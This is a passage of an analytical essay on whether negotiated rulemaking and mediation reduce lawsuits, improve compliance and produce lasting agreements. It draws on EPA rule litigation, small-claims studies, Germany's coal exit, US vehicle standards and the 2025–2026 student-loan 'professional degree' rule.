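| Inconsistent limits under two methods of assessing fuel | Amerada Hess, in court | No | EPA admitted the error and amended the rule |
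| Liability of truck firms for fuel that fell short of the standards | National Tank Truck Carriers, in court | No | EPA agreed in a settlement to revise the rule |
| Cuts in nitrogen oxides | API, in a petition to EPA | No; the committee never discussed cuts | EPA refused in 1997 |
| A quota for renewable ingredients, in a separate rule | API, in court | No; API thought it broke the agreement | The court struck it down in 1995 |

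For the first four rows, the "no" comes from Kerwin and Langbein, who reported that the issues in court were not among those the committee had negotiated. Coglianese objects that the companies were still suing over the rule the talks had produced. Both can be true, because the committee had agreed on an outline, and the full rule contained much that the outline didn't cover.

Siegler explains the last two rows. The negotiators had discussed but not settled whether the Clean Air Act would allow a tiny increase in nitrogen oxides, and nobody had suggested requiring a reduction. In 1993 EPA proposed requiring a substantial one. The agreement did not mention a reduction, which API took to mean that none would be required and EPA took to mean that it was free to require one.

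In 1994, under pressure from ethanol producers, EPA issued the separate rule. It required 30 per cent of the oxygen in the new gasoline to come from renewable sources, which at the time meant mostly ethanol. API saw this as a betrayal, because the negotiators had designed the agreement not to favour any particular additive.

API won that case on the ground that EPA had exceeded its powers under the Clean Air Act, and didn't mention the agreement to the judges. Its lawyers had warned the oil companies all along to treat the deal as an unenforceable "gentlemen's agreement", a view that Judge Posner's ruling on student loans later supported. The companies had hoped for settled requirements until at least 2000 and more than three years to prepare, but they got less than one year between the main rule and the start of the programme.

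Venezuela and Brazil, which also had no seat in the negotiations, separately challenged the rule at the World Trade Organization. The WTO ruled that the baselines for foreign refiners were discriminatory, and EPA had to revise the rule again.

On a narrow reading, the gasoline case fits Harter's claim, since nobody sued over a term the committee had accepted. But almost any agreement leaves out something that matters to somebody, and the shorter the agreement, the easier it is to say that a lawsuit concerned something else. An agreement that leaves most of a rule open to dispute can't do much to protect that rule in court.

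### Did anyone sue over what the committee had agreed?

The evidence from the other five challenged rules is mixed. Two of them had no full consensus to depart from. The committee on injecting hazardous waste underground failed to agree, and ACUS (2017) classifies the asbestos negotiation as only a partial consensus.

The drinking water rule supports Harter. The American Water Works Association, a committee member, sued over a monitoring procedure that it said EPA had added after publishing the proposed rule.

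The rule on wood furniture coatings is a counterexample to his claim. Environmental groups on the committee worried that furniture makers would replace the regulated chemicals with other dangerous ones, so the parties agreed to include a list of substances "of potential concern". EPA included the list in its final rule, as agreed, but three chemical industry associations that had taken no part in the talks sued over it.

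The equipment leaks rule is a harder case. The Chemical Manufacturers Association and Dow both sued, although they had been represented in the talks. Most of their complaints were about other parts of the larger rule, but some were about the section on leaks, which EPA had left largely as the committee wrote it. One concerned compressors, which the industry had overlooked during the negotiation. An EPA official told Coglianese that he had noticed the oversight at the time. The industry got the change it wanted in a settlement.

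Harter's claim is therefore wrong as he stated it. A narrower claim is better supported, that participants seldom sue over a term they knowingly accepted. This is somewhat useful to an agency whose likely opponents are few enough to all take part in the negotiation. It doesn't protect the agency from lawsuits by outsiders, who made no promise, or by a participant who discovers a problem after signing.

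Coglianese suggests that negotiation can give people more to fight about, such as who gets to take part and what the agreement meant. A party that made concessions to win a point may also resent losing it more than if there had been no deal. API's reaction to the ethanol rule fits this description, but nobody can know whether it would have objected less without a negotiation, since the quota would have hurt its members either way.

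### What a lawsuit does and doesn't reveal

Harter also complained, with some justification, that the study overlooked differences between lawsuits. Two of the challenges don't look like the breakdown of an agreement. Filing a petition can be a way to keep talking, as it was for the drinking water association. It had only 45 days to sue under the statute, so it filed to protect its position, discussed its concerns with EPA for several months and then withdrew. The other challenge, Amerada Hess's lawsuit, led EPA to correct a mistake.

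But lawsuits over conventional rules are much the same. Parties brought 322 cases over EPA rules in the main appeals court between 1979 and 1990. Judges decided only 29 per cent of them after a full hearing, and the parties dropped 47 per cent. Judges decided two of the six cases over negotiated rules, a similar share. A comparison that excludes friendly or technical lawsuits over negotiated rules has to exclude them for conventional rules too. The cases over negotiated rules don't seem to have been smaller either, since they combined 3.7 petitions on average, compared with 3.0 for EPA cases in general.

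A rule can also be disputed without a lawsuit. The farmworker rule counts as unchallenged because nobody had taken it to court by the time of the study, but Congress had postponed its deadlines, EPA had repeatedly revised it, and farmworkers' advocates were threatening to sue. API's long dispute over nitrogen oxides doesn't appear in the court records because API petitioned the agency instead.

Harter's remaining defence was that delays and lawsuits mattered little because negotiated rules were better. Coglianese replied that Harter had offered no credible evidence for this. Harter is right that a good rule could be worth a delay and a lawsuit, but the claim that negotiated rules were better remains unproven because neither participants' ratings nor court records can establish it.

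### How often agencies negotiate

Agencies have rarely used negotiated rulemaking. In 1993, President Clinton told 18 departments and agencies to find at least one rule each to negotiate or explain why they could not, and he repeated the push in 1995. But in 1996, the busiest year in the study, agencies completed only seven negotiated rules out of 3,762 final rules. Background papers for a workshop that the Interior Department and EPA co-sponsored report more than 30 negotiated rulemakings between 1996 and 2005, or about three a year.

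Some negotiated rulemaking is compulsory. By 1997, at least a dozen statutes required particular agencies to negotiate particular rules, including the Education Department's rules on student aid.

Agencies can also talk to the affected parties without seeking a consensus. Siegler says API often preferred this. It would bring data to EPA, discuss possible approaches in individual meetings, and answer the staff's questions before and after EPA proposed a rule. EPA made three air pollution rules for the oil industry this way. Nobody sued over two of them, and API settled its challenge to the third in return for minor amendments. These cases suggest that some of the benefit people attribute to consensus may come from talking early, though three rules are weak evidence and private meetings with one industry raise a problem of fairness.

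## Are mediated and negotiated agreements carried out?

A rule or settlement that is never challenged in court can still change nothing if people don't do what it requires. In the first decade of environmental mediation, the parties usually carried out agreements about a single site, but they fully carried out fewer than half of their agreements about policy.

*Resolving Environmental Disputes* (Bingham, 1986) surveyed mediation between 1974 and 1984. Bingham interviewed mediators and parties and analysed 161 cases. The parties sought an agreement in 132 of these cases and reached one in 78 per cent of them. Where she could learn what happened next, the parties had fully carried out 80 per cent of the site-specific agreements but only 41 per cent of the policy agreements.

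Talks led to an agreement that the parties fully carried out in an estimated 62 per cent of site disputes (0.78 × 0.80) and 32 per cent of policy disputes (0.78 × 0.41). These estimates assume that both kinds of dispute ended in agreement equally often, because the 78 per cent covers them together. They also assume that agreements with unknown results fared as well as the others. Those agreements may have fared worse, since people have little reason to keep track of an agreement that came to nothing. If Bingham had lost track of a quarter of the site agreements, and the parties had carried out none of those, the estimate for site disputes would fall to 47 per cent.

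Even the 80 per cent figure doesn't show that mediation makes people more likely to carry out their agreements. Bingham's cases were not comparable with the available data on litigation, so she had no benchmark. She also found that success depended partly on how well the mediator had assessed the case beforehand and how much the parties wanted a deal. A mediator who turns away unpromising cases will have a better record than an equally skilled one who accepts every case.

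### Agreements that someone else must enact

The most likely reason for the gap is that the people who sign a site agreement can usually carry it out themselves. The Homestake Mining Company didn't need anyone's permission to set up a compensation scheme or publish its research on water quality. An agreement about policy usually needs a legislature or an agency to act, and that body may not have signed it or even attended the talks. Bingham's list of factors that affected success includes direct participation by people with the authority to implement an agreement.

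The National Coal Policy Project is an extreme example. The environmental groups and companies that took part could only argue for their several hundred proposals, and most never became law.

The coal project also shows why "fully implemented" is a harsh measure for a long agreement. A package of several hundred proposals fails if Congress ignores just one. If parties had a 90 per cent chance of carrying out each term, independently of the others, they would fully carry out 81 per cent of agreements with two terms but only 39 per cent of those with nine. These figures are close to Bingham's only by coincidence, and in practice terms often succeed or fail together. But if policy agreements tend to be longer than site agreements, length alone could produce part of the gap.

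Policy agreements can also fail at an extra step, because a government has to adopt them before anyone can carry them out. Negotiated rulemaking reduces this risk by giving the agency that will issue the rule a seat on the committee that drafts it, though the agency can still change the text.

An agency may still lack the money to do what it promised. *Binding Parties to Agreements in Environmental Disputes* (Bacow and Wheeler, 1991) describes how Massachusetts towns hesitated to accept hazardous waste plants even though the state promised to monitor them carefully. The towns feared that the legislature would not keep paying for the monitoring.

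### Why signatories break agreements

People who could carry out an agreement sometimes choose not to. Bacow and Wheeler explain that this is a particular risk in environmental disputes because one side usually has to do its part long before the other. Once the neighbours have let a landfill open, for example, its operator has most of what it wanted, while they have only its promise to limit the damage. At a flea market, by contrast, the buyer pays and takes the goods on the spot, so neither side relies on a promise.

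The two sides may also never need each other again. A union and an employer have a reason to honour this year's contract because they will have to negotiate the next one. Parties to environmental disputes occasionally have a continuing relationship too. In 1979 the Brown Paper Company, the largest source of sulphur dioxide in New Hampshire, agreed to spend more than $16.5 million on reducing pollution. In return, EPA relaxed requirements that might have driven it out of business. The company had a strong incentive to comply because it would depend on EPA's goodwill for years. A developer who wants to build a single waste plant in a town has much less reason to care what the town thinks afterwards.

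A signatory can also change its position because new people have taken charge of it, which isn't quite the same as breaking its word. In the early 1970s, the town of Jackson, Wyoming, needed a new sewage plant, and the county feared that the plant would encourage too much building in rural areas. With EPA officials mediating, the two governments agreed to an annual limit on new sewer connections. Then a majority that favoured growth took over the county commission, and the final agreement set a much higher limit.

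Bacow and Wheeler recommend designing agreements so that the parties gain by keeping them. In one case, a landfill operator wanted to expand, but neighbours complained about litter blowing off the site. The operator agreed to pay each year into a fund that the town could use to hire teenagers to clean up. At the end of the year, the town and the operator would split whatever was left. This gave the operator a reason to cover its rubbish and the town a reason not to complain about minor litter, and neither side had to prove that the other had broken the agreement.

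### Small debts in Maine

If people keep promises more readily than they obey orders, they should comply more often with negotiated rules than with rules an agency imposes. Small claims courts offer a way to test the premise because they produce similar obligations, some that the parties agreed to and some that the court imposed.

In *Mediation in Small Claims Court*, McEwen and Maiman (1984) studied contested claims of up to $800 in Maine. Some claims went straight to a judge. In others, the parties first met with a mediator, usually for 20 to 40 minutes. If they settled, the judge almost always approved the terms, which then became the court's judgment. A settlement therefore had the same legal force as an order after a trial, which makes this a good setting for testing the effect of consent.

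Researchers drew 403 cases from six courts and interviewed the litigants four to eight weeks after the hearing. When a defendant had not yet paid in full, the researchers checked again six to eighteen months after the hearing. In 316 cases the defendant owed something, nearly always money.

| How the case ended | Cases | Complied in full | Did not comply at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement with a mediator | 114 | 80.7% | 7.0% |
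| Settlement without a mediator | 29 | 48.3% | 13.8% |
| Trial after mediation failed | 36 | 61.1% | 25.0% |
| Trial without mediation | 137 | 44.5% | 35.0% |

Full compliance was nearly twice as likely after a mediated settlement as after a trial without mediation. McEwen and Maiman think consent was a large part of the reason, because people feel more bound by an obligation they have accepted.

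Settlements reached without a mediator fit this view less well. Those defendants had also consented, but they were barely more likely to pay in full than defendants who went straight to trial. They were much more likely to pay something, so consent may help more with starting to pay than with finishing. McEwen and Maiman's statistical model supports this reading. After adjusting for factors such as debt size and the defendant's income, they found that a typical defendant was about 11 percentage points less likely to pay anything after a trial than after a settlement. But among defendants who paid something, they found no reliable difference between trials and settlements in who paid in full.

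Defendants complied in full with 74 per cent of settlements, with or without a mediator, and 48 per cent of judgments after a trial. Part of this gap arose because the parties arranged for immediate payment in 35 per cent of settlements but only 9 per cent of judgments. Without those cases, the compliance rates are 61 and 44 per cent, and the gap shrinks from 26 points to 17.

Mediated settlements also required smaller payments, averaging 55 per cent of the original claim compared with 80 per cent for judgments. Multiplying these shares by the rates of full compliance suggests that creditors recovered about 44 per cent of their claims after a mediated settlement and 36 per cent after a trial without mediation. This rough estimate ignores partial payments, but it suggests a considerably smaller benefit to creditors than the compliance rates do.

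### Did reliable payers end up in mediation?

Nobody assigned the Maine cases at random, so the difference could be a selection effect. People who intended to pay may have been more willing to try mediation.

The evidence is against self-selection as the explanation for higher compliance after mediation. In 41 per cent of the cases the parties had no choice of procedure, or thought they had none, because some judges sent every contested case to a mediator and on some days no mediator was available. Defendants who settled in mediation complied in full 82 per cent of the time when the parties had chosen mediation and 78 per cent when the court had required it. After a trial without mediation, the rates were 45 per cent for those who had turned mediation down and 44 per cent for those who had never had the option.

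A selection effect could also arise at the end of the session. About a third of mediations failed, and the defendants who refused to settle may have been the ones who didn't want to pay. Compliance with the settlements would then look high simply because the defendants least willing to pay had gone to trial.

Of the 150 defendants who tried mediation, whether or not they settled, 114 (76 per cent) complied in full, compared with 44.5 per cent of those who had only a trial. If mediation merely separated good payers from bad ones, the whole group that tried it should have paid no better than the group that went straight to trial.

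Just over half of the defendants who tried mediation were businesses, landlords, professionals or government agencies, compared with 36 per cent of those who had only a trial, and such defendants paid more reliably than individuals. If the trial-only group had contained the same mix, about 48 per cent would have complied in full. That still leaves a gap of 28 points, so neither the type of defendant nor the failure of some mediations can explain most of the difference.

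### Defendants who admit part of the debt

These calculations can adjust only for characteristics that the researchers recorded. Vidmar (1987), in *Assessing the Effects of Case Characteristics and Settlement Forum on Dispute Outcomes*, defends his earlier argument that they had missed an important one, whether the defendant admits owing part of the claim. A defendant sued for $750 may admit owing $500 and dispute only the rest. Such a defendant has less to argue about and already accepts an obligation to pay, so may be more likely both to settle and to pay afterwards. In the Ontario court Vidmar studied, mediation settled 74 per cent of cases in which the defendant admitted part of the debt and 51 per cent of those in which the defendant denied all of it.

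In *The Relative Significance of Disputing Forum and Dispute Characteristics for Outcome*, McEwen and Maiman (1986) reanalysed the Ontario data to see whether the procedure still mattered when they compared similar cases.

| Defendants who paid at least part of what they owed | After mediation | After trial |
|---|---|---|
| Had admitted part of the debt | 93% of 30 | 84% of 17 |
| Had denied all of it | 100% of 8 | 48% of 29 |
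| All | 95% of 38 | 61% of 46 |

They conclude that the procedure matters more than what the defendant admits. But the same figures show that Vidmar had found a real selection effect. Seventy-nine per cent of the mediated defendants had admitted part of the debt, compared with 37 per cent of the tried ones. If the tried cases had contained the same mix of admissions as the mediated ones, about 76 per cent of the defendants would have paid something instead of 61 per cent, so admissions account for about 15 points of the 34-point gap. More than half of the remaining gap comes from the eight mediated defendants who had denied the whole debt and then all paid something, but eight people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

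Vidmar's own reanalysis concerned a different question, whether the parties compromised or one side got everything. He counted cases that settled soon after the mediation session as mediated, because the litigants told him the session had produced the settlement. With the cases classified this way, what the defendant had admitted predicted the result slightly better than the procedure did. He was more cautious about compliance. He thought neither set of data could show why mediated defendants paid more, because the Ontario sample was too small and the Maine researchers had not recorded what defendants admitted.

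He also questioned whether consent was what made mediation work. His team watched 204 mediation sessions and 73 trials. The mediators often hinted that the defendant had better pay, and sometimes mentioned what could happen otherwise. None of the judges discussed payment. If this pressure explains the difference, a judge could probably get some of the same benefit by spending a minute on how and when the defendant will pay.

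McEwen and Maiman reported in 1986 that, in a second sample from Maine, 84 per cent of defendants who paid something after mediation did so without further legal action, compared with 51 per cent of those who paid after a trial. This is evidence that mediation left defendants more willing to pay, but a stern mediator might have had the same effect.

### The Boston courts

A later study, Wissler's *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court* (1995), found much less difference between the procedures. Wissler interviewed litigants from four Boston-area courts 6 to 12 weeks after their hearings. Defendants had complied in full with 62 per cent of mediated settlements, 60 per cent of judgments after a trial alone, and 71 per cent of judgments after mediation had failed. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. If all the cases that tried mediation are counted together,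 as with the Maine cases, the rate of full compliance is about 66 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for trial alone.

The two studies' results differ mainly for trials. In Maine's first round of interviews, conducted at a similar stage, defendants had complied in full with 73 per cent of mediated settlements but only 35 per cent of judgments after a trial alone. The main result to explain is therefore the high rate of payment after trials in Boston.

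Uneven response rates are one possible reason. Wissler interviewed about 60 per cent of the litigants who had tried mediation. Among those who had only a trial, she interviewed 36 per cent in two of the courts and 16 per cent in the other two. Defendants who had paid may have been more willing to talk, but Wissler doubts this, because plaintiffs who had not received their money would have been keen to complain, and because defendants whose mediation had failed also often paid, even though their response rate was good.

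The timing of the interviews may also have made mediation look worse. In Boston, 38 per cent of mediated settlements included a payment schedule, compared with 8 per cent of judgments. A defendant who was paying on schedule could still appear in the figures as having paid only part.

Wissler's results don't support Vidmar's explanation either, since defendants who had admitted part of the debt were no more likely to pay. Defendants paid a larger share when they owed a small sum and when that sum was a small fraction of the original claim.

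Wissler's study is especially useful for judging whether satisfaction predicts compliance, because she measured both. People who settled in mediation were more satisfied with the process than people who had only a trial, and thought it fairer, but the rates of full compliance were almost the same. Defendants' satisfaction with the process or the result did not reliably predict payment either. Satisfaction with the process was weakly linked to payment, but the link was no longer statistically significant once Wissler corrected for the number of relationships she had tested. Vidmar found no link between perceived fairness and payment in Ontario, but in Maine, defendants who thought the outcome fair were more likely to pay at least something. If satisfaction does affect compliance, the effect is probably not large.

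### Broader reviews and environmental cases

*The Effectiveness of Using Mediation in Selected Civil Law Disputes* (Lawrence, Nugent and Scarfone, 2007), a review for the Department of Justice Canada, covers a wider range of civil disputes and is more favourable to mediation. It combined five estimates of mediation's effect on people's perception of compliance. The average was +0.16, where zero would mean no difference. The only estimate from a study that assigned cases at random was larger, at +0.27, but too imprecise to rule out no effect. Together with the Maine and Boston results, this suggests that mediation may improve compliance with private obligations, though probably by much less than the Maine figures imply.

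Environmental enforcement cases are closer to regulation than debt cases are, but some studies of them have measured success without checking whether the agreements were carried out. *Mediating environmental enforcement disputes* covers 19 cases involving Florida's main environmental agency. Mediation settled more than 70 per cent of them, and the participants were very satisfied. The study calls mediation effective on this basis, but neither measure shows whether polluters then did what they had promised.

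### From debts to regulations

The small claims studies help isolate the effect of consent because a settlement and a judgment carry the same legal force. Creditors also know whether they have been paid. But small claims defendants consent for themselves, whereas a negotiated regulation may bind thousands of companies that had no seat on the committee. Any sense of obligation that comes from making a promise can't apply to those companies. A trade association may have agreed on their behalf, but Bacow and Wheeler point out that some organisations can't bind their members, though they consider this problem rare.

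Complying with a regulation also differs from paying a debt. Most of the debtors had to make a single payment or a short series of payments, while a factory may have to control its emissions every day for decades, and its neighbours can't easily tell whether it does. Over decades, inspections, penalties and the cost of compliance are likely to matter more than good intentions at the signing.

The studies' findings about the terms of agreements are more useful to a regulator. In Maine, defendants complied in full in all 14 cases in which the plaintiff also had to do something, such as repairing a faulty swimming pool before collecting the money owed for it. Negotiators can likewise make each benefit a company receives depend on its completing a specific piece of work.

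Debtors in both Maine and Boston also paid more reliably when they owed less. A committee negotiating a rule can likewise raise the compliance rate by asking for little, so an agency that finds unusually good compliance with a negotiated rule should check how much the rule requires before crediting the negotiation.

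## Do agreements last, and do they achieve what they were meant to?

Agreements on public policy often have to outlast the governments that adopt them. In 2019, Germany's coal commission drew up a timetable of nearly twenty years, and in 2011, American carmakers accepted emissions standards that ran until 2025. Politicians kept some parts of both deals and changed others. The American government adopted almost all of a 2025 agreement on student loans, but within eight months of the agreement, a judge found that it probably conflicted with the law.

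### Germany's coal exit

In June 2018 the German government appointed a commission to plan the end of coal power. Its members included trade unions, industry associations, environmental organisations, scientists and people from the mining regions. On 26 January 2019, 27 of the 28 voting members approved a plan. Germany would cut its coal capacity from more than 40 gigawatts to about 17 by 2030 and close the last plant by 2038, or by 2035 if a later review found that feasible. The mining regions would get €40 billion over twenty years. The commission also advised against opening Datteln 4, an almost finished hard-coal plant. The environmental organisations voted for the plan but recorded their view that 2038 was too late.

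The commission could only advise, so the government and parliament decided whether to follow its plan. The federal government first departed from it in January 2020, when it held separate talks with the owners of the lignite plants and then settled a closure schedule with the coal states. The commission had asked for closures at a steady pace, but the schedule bunched them together and kept many of the largest units open until shortly before the deadlines. Eight former members publicly accused the government of abandoning the compromise. Datteln 4 began commercial operation that May. In July parliament passed the coal exit law, which kept the 2038 deadline and promised the lignite companies €4.35 billion. It also passed a companion law that gave the regions up to €40 billion.

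The regions got their money, and the government loosened the terms that mattered most to the environmental organisations. This was probably because the states and the plant owners took part in the second round of bargaining and the environmental organisations didn't.

After Russia cut its gas deliveries in 2022, parliament let coal plants return from the reserve to the market until spring 2024. In October 2022 the energy company RWE agreed with the federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia to stop burning lignite in the Rhineland by 2030, eight years early. In exchange, two units that should have closed at the end of 2022 ran for up to fifteen months longer, and RWE could dig up the hamlet of Lützerath for the coal underneath it. The coalition that took office in 2025 kept 2038 as the final date for the rest of the country.

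### Vehicle standards for 2017–2025

In July 2011 thirteen carmakers, which sold more than 90 per cent of new vehicles in the United States, wrote letters supporting federal standards for model years 2017 to 2025. The headline target was an average of 54.5 miles per gallon by 2025. California, which can set stricter standards of its own with federal permission, agreed to accept vehicles that met the federal ones. The process was looser than a rulemaking committee's, since officials negotiated largely with one company at a time. EPA issued the final rule in August 2012. The companies got a single national standard and a review halfway through, in which EPA had to decide by April 2018 whether the standards for 2022 to 2025 were still appropriate.

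The agreement began to break down over that review. EPA confirmed the standards on 13 January 2017, a week before President Obama left office and more than a year before the deadline. Carmakers complained that the agency had rushed, and asked the new administration to reopen the decision. They also had a commercial reason, as petrol had become cheap and buyers were choosing larger vehicles. EPA reopened the review in March 2017 and concluded in April 2018 that the standards were too strict. In September 2019 the administration withdrew California's permission, and in spring 2020 it cut the required yearly improvement from about 5 per cent to 1.5 per cent.

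By then the companies had split. In July 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen had promised California that they would improve by 3.7 per cent a year whatever the federal government did. Volkswagen made this promise although it had refused to support the 2011 deal, while General Motors and Toyota, which had supported the deal, sided with the administration in court over California's powers. Under President Biden, EPA tightened the standards again in December 2021, starting with model year 2023.

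The emissions standards agreed in 2011 applied unchanged for four of the nine model years they covered, so a carmaker that planned its engines around them had the rules it expected for less than half that period. Weaker standards applied in 2021 and 2022, and EPA wrote new ones for the last three years.

### Student-loan limits

The Education Department has to negotiate most of its rules on student aid, but they often change with the president. In 2014 it issued a rule on career programmes that leave students with debts they can't repay, then repealed it in 2019 and wrote a new one in 2023. Its committees failed to reach consensus each time, so these reversals are weak evidence about whether agreements last. The 2025 negotiation over loan limits is a better test because the committee did agree.

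In July 2025 Congress ended a programme that had let graduate students borrow the full cost of their degrees. Most graduate students could now borrow up to $20,500 a year and $100,000 in total, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Reimagining and Improving Student Education (RISE) Negotiated Rulemaking Committee* (2025). Students on "professional" degrees could borrow up to $50,000 a year and $200,000 in total. Congress relied on an existing regulation to define "professional". Higher Ed Dive's *States sue over Education Department's professional student definition* reports that the regulation described such degrees in general terms and gave ten examples, including law and medicine, but did not limit the category to them. The RISE committee had to decide which other degrees qualified.

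The committee met for nine days between September and November 2025. On 5 November the department proposed that a professional degree should generally be a doctorate, take at least six years of study and lead to a licence. The degree would also have to fall within the same group of official subject codes as one of the listed fields. Carrasco reports in *Consensus Reached*, written for the association of student financial aid administrators, that the department's figures the next day showed more than 2,000 doctoral programmes with a suitable subject code, of which only about 650 led to a licence.

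When the negotiators showed where they stood, some held their thumbs sideways. Nicholas Kent, the department's under secretary, told them they didn't have to love the definition as long as they could "live with it". He also warned that if they failed to agree, the department would reconsider its whole proposal and might write something new without them. Later that day, every member except a representative of veterans with student loans, who abstained, supported the full package of 17 proposals. Because they voted on the package, the result doesn't show that each would have accepted the definition on its own. Kent had also assured them that the definition could withstand legal scrutiny.

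The department then published a proposed rule in January 2026, received more than 80,000 comments and issued the final rule on 1 May. According to the U.S. Department of Education's *RISE Final Rule Fact Sheet*, it kept "the vast majority of this consensus language" and made only minor revisions. Supporters of negotiated rulemaking hope agencies will follow a committee's consensus in this way. A second committee, which worked on other parts of the same law, had also reached consensus, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

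The final rule recognised eleven fields as professional but left out nursing, physical therapy, education, architecture and social work. WTOP's *25 States Sue After Trump Administration Determines Nursing Isn't a 'Professional Degree'* (2026) reported that 25 states and the District of Columbia sued on 19 May. Organisations of nurses, therapists and physician assistants also sued. When the U.S. Department of Education described the committee, it mentioned colleges, borrowers and groups representing taxpayers, but no health profession.

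The plaintiffs argued that the department had added requirements Congress never enacted. Judge Beryl Howell thought they would probably win. On 24 June she suspended the definition because it likely conflicted with federal law, according to Mondaq's *A Tale Of Two More Matters*. The extra requirements included a doctorate and the right to practise without supervision, the chief policy officer of a physician assistants' group told KATC in *Physician assistant groups push Congress for permanent student loan protections*.

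To comply with the order, the department issued a temporary list of 29 degrees. It added nursing but removed theology, which the negotiated rule had included (Los Angeles Times, *Nursing gains 'professional' label for student loans after judge's ruling*, 2026). The department warned that the list might change again. It suggested that colleges consider applying the lower limits to the newly added programmes so that students would not lose part of their loans midway through a degree (Mountain Media News, *What's a professional graduate degree?*). Teachers' and other unions later filed another suit, partly because education degrees were still excluded, and the department continued to defend its definition (Higher Ed Dive, *Unions sue Education Department over 'professional' degree rule*).

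The judge's order is preliminary, and the department could still win, but even then it will not have got the settled rule that a consensus is supposed to provide. This could happen even if everyone on the committee kept their promises. The negotiators could agree on a narrow definition, but they could not change what the statute meant. A committee that negotiates close to the limits of a statute needs independent legal advice, because the agency that wants the deal has reason to be optimistic about its chances in court.

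### Why agreements come apart

People can overrate a new government as a cause of breakdown, though it is the most obvious one. In Germany, the chancellor whose government appointed the commission was still in office when the government loosened the plan. In the United States, the carmakers asked for a new review before President Trump's EPA had changed anything. The election gave them an opportunity, but their interests had already shifted. They had supported the standards partly to avoid one set of rules in California and another elsewhere. Once they thought they could weaken the standard and still have only one, they had less reason to defend the original numbers. When the administration's attack on California's powers put the single standard itself at risk, several companies changed sides again.

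An agreement can be vulnerable if the law doesn't fully back it, even when nobody has changed their mind. The American fuel economy agreement covered nine years, but the law lets the Transportation Department set standards for no more than five model years at a time. The department's figures for 2022 to 2025 were only provisional, so making them binding would have required a new rulemaking. Promised funding is easier to protect. Germany wrote the €40 billion for its mining regions into law, and two later changes of government did not undo it.

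New facts are a better reason to change an agreement. The gas shortage of 2022 was a real emergency that the coal commission had not planned for. Parliament set an end date for the return of the reserve plants and left the final deadline unchanged, which was roughly the right response. Cheap petrol was also a new fact, though the carmakers and environmental groups disagreed about how much it mattered.

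Whether a change counts as a breach depends more on how the parties make it than on its size. RWE's early exit from lignite was a much bigger change than opening one plant, Datteln 4. But the commission had said that an earlier exit date would need negotiation with the owners, so the 2022 deal at least resembled the procedure its members had accepted. Opening Datteln 4 went directly against their advice. The government broke no law, since the commission had no legal power to stop it, but the members who felt betrayed had good reason to.

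The vehicle standards are harder to classify. The 2018 decision to weaken them came out of the review that the carmakers had asked for in 2011, and EPA met the agreed deadline, so formally it was an orderly revision. But EPA ran the review alone, which let each administration use it to reach the answer it preferred. Obama's officials finished it early to protect the standards, and Trump's then reopened it to weaken them. Withdrawing California's permission was closer to a breach, because nothing in the deal provided for it.

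A review clause is therefore of little use unless the parties also agree on who will conduct the review, when it will start and what evidence would justify a change. Negotiators seem to neglect this, since participants in Emerson and colleagues' survey rated provision for change lowest.

### Power, talk and the content of decisions

An agreement can also last for decades without doing much good. Bingham found that parties usually carried out site agreements, but this doesn't show whether the sites got any cleaner. Researchers have rarely checked such results, and *How do environmental governance processes shape evaluation of outcomes by stakeholders?* describes claims about participation and its ecological results as "often presumed, but rarely proven".

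The largest attempt to fill this gap is a 2023 study by Jens Newig and colleagues in Germany, which combined published case studies of 305 environmental decisions in 22 Western democracies. Like Beierle and Cayford, the researchers coded the case studies to compare them statistically. An earlier paper by Kochskämper and Newig explains this method, called a case survey.

Newig and colleagues scored each process on how intensively the participants and organisers communicated, how far the participants could shape the decision, and how widely the process represented different groups. They then used regression to see which of these features went with stronger environmental provisions in the resulting plan, agreement or permit.

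All three features made a difference, and power over the decision was the most stable predictor of strong provisions. More intensive communication was associated with stronger provisions on conservation but not on environmental health. These results suggest that agencies don't need to keep tight control to protect the environment, and that talking is not enough when participants can't affect the result.

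An agency that cares about the environment may be more willing to share power and may also adopt stronger provisions whatever the participants do. To address this selection problem, Newig and colleagues controlled for the agency's own goals, and the effects remained. Other, less plausible explanations are still possible. Agencies may hand over power more readily when the problem is easy or the opposition weak, and the published cases may again lean towards successes.

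Shared power does not automatically favour the environment. Participants' own attitude to the environment was another strong predictor, though its importance varied with the context. A veto for a committee of mine owners would presumably have a different effect from a veto for their neighbours. The safest conclusion is that participants with real power use it, and that on average, in these cases, they used it to strengthen environmental protection.

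Rose, Newig and Jager (2025), in *Does participatory governance help address long-term environmental problems?*, analysed 303 decisions from the group's database and separated long-term problems, such as nuclear waste and the loss of species, from short-term ones. For long-term problems, intensive deliberation was associated with better decisions, while the representation of environmental and economic interests made no difference. For short-term problems, they found the opposite. If this is right, a government planning a coal exit, for example, should focus less on representing every interest and more on giving members time to deliberate. However, the analysis draws on largely the same cases as the 2023 analysis, so it doesn't independently confirm that participation works.

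A more basic limitation of both studies is that they measure what people decided, not what happened afterwards. Rose and colleagues count a problem as successfully addressed when the decision is likely to benefit the environment more than the other available options. By that standard, the German plan of January 2019 could have scored well on the day the commission approved it, before anyone had closed a plant or opened Datteln 4.

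In *Can participation improve environmental governance?*, Newig, Kochskämper and colleagues (2017) compared three European cases of water planning. They found the most effective plans and implementation in the process that had two-way dialogue, good facilitation and voluntary commitments by the stakeholders. Participation increased knowledge and trust across the cases, so these benefits alone probably don't explain why one process did better. But three cases are too few to separate the effects of dialogue, facilitation and commitments.

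Learning doesn't seem to explain it either. In *Learning in participatory environmental governance*, Newig, Jager and colleagues (2019) looked at whether participants deliberated, built their capacities and produced better-informed decisions. They expected this learning to improve environmental results, but none of the kinds they tested had a significant effect once they accounted for the process and its context.

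### Measured results in rivers and fisheries

In a 2015 study of 357 American watersheds, Tyler Scott used environmental measurements to compare those that had a collaborative group with those that didn't. In these groups, landowners, officials and environmentalists worked together on managing the water. Streams had better water chemistry and habitat where such groups existed. The gains were larger where the groups did hands-on work, such as restoring a stream, than where they only planned or coordinated.

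Collaborative groups don't appear at random. They may form where residents are richer or more concerned about their rivers, and such places might have had cleaner water anyway. They may also form where pollution is worst, which would make them look less effective than they are. Scott adjusted for recorded differences between the watersheds, so his comparison is much more informative than a list of successful groups, but he couldn't rule out the effects of unmeasured differences, such as local enthusiasm. The groups he studied also did more than negotiate agreements, so the study is stronger evidence for collaboration in general than for consensus.

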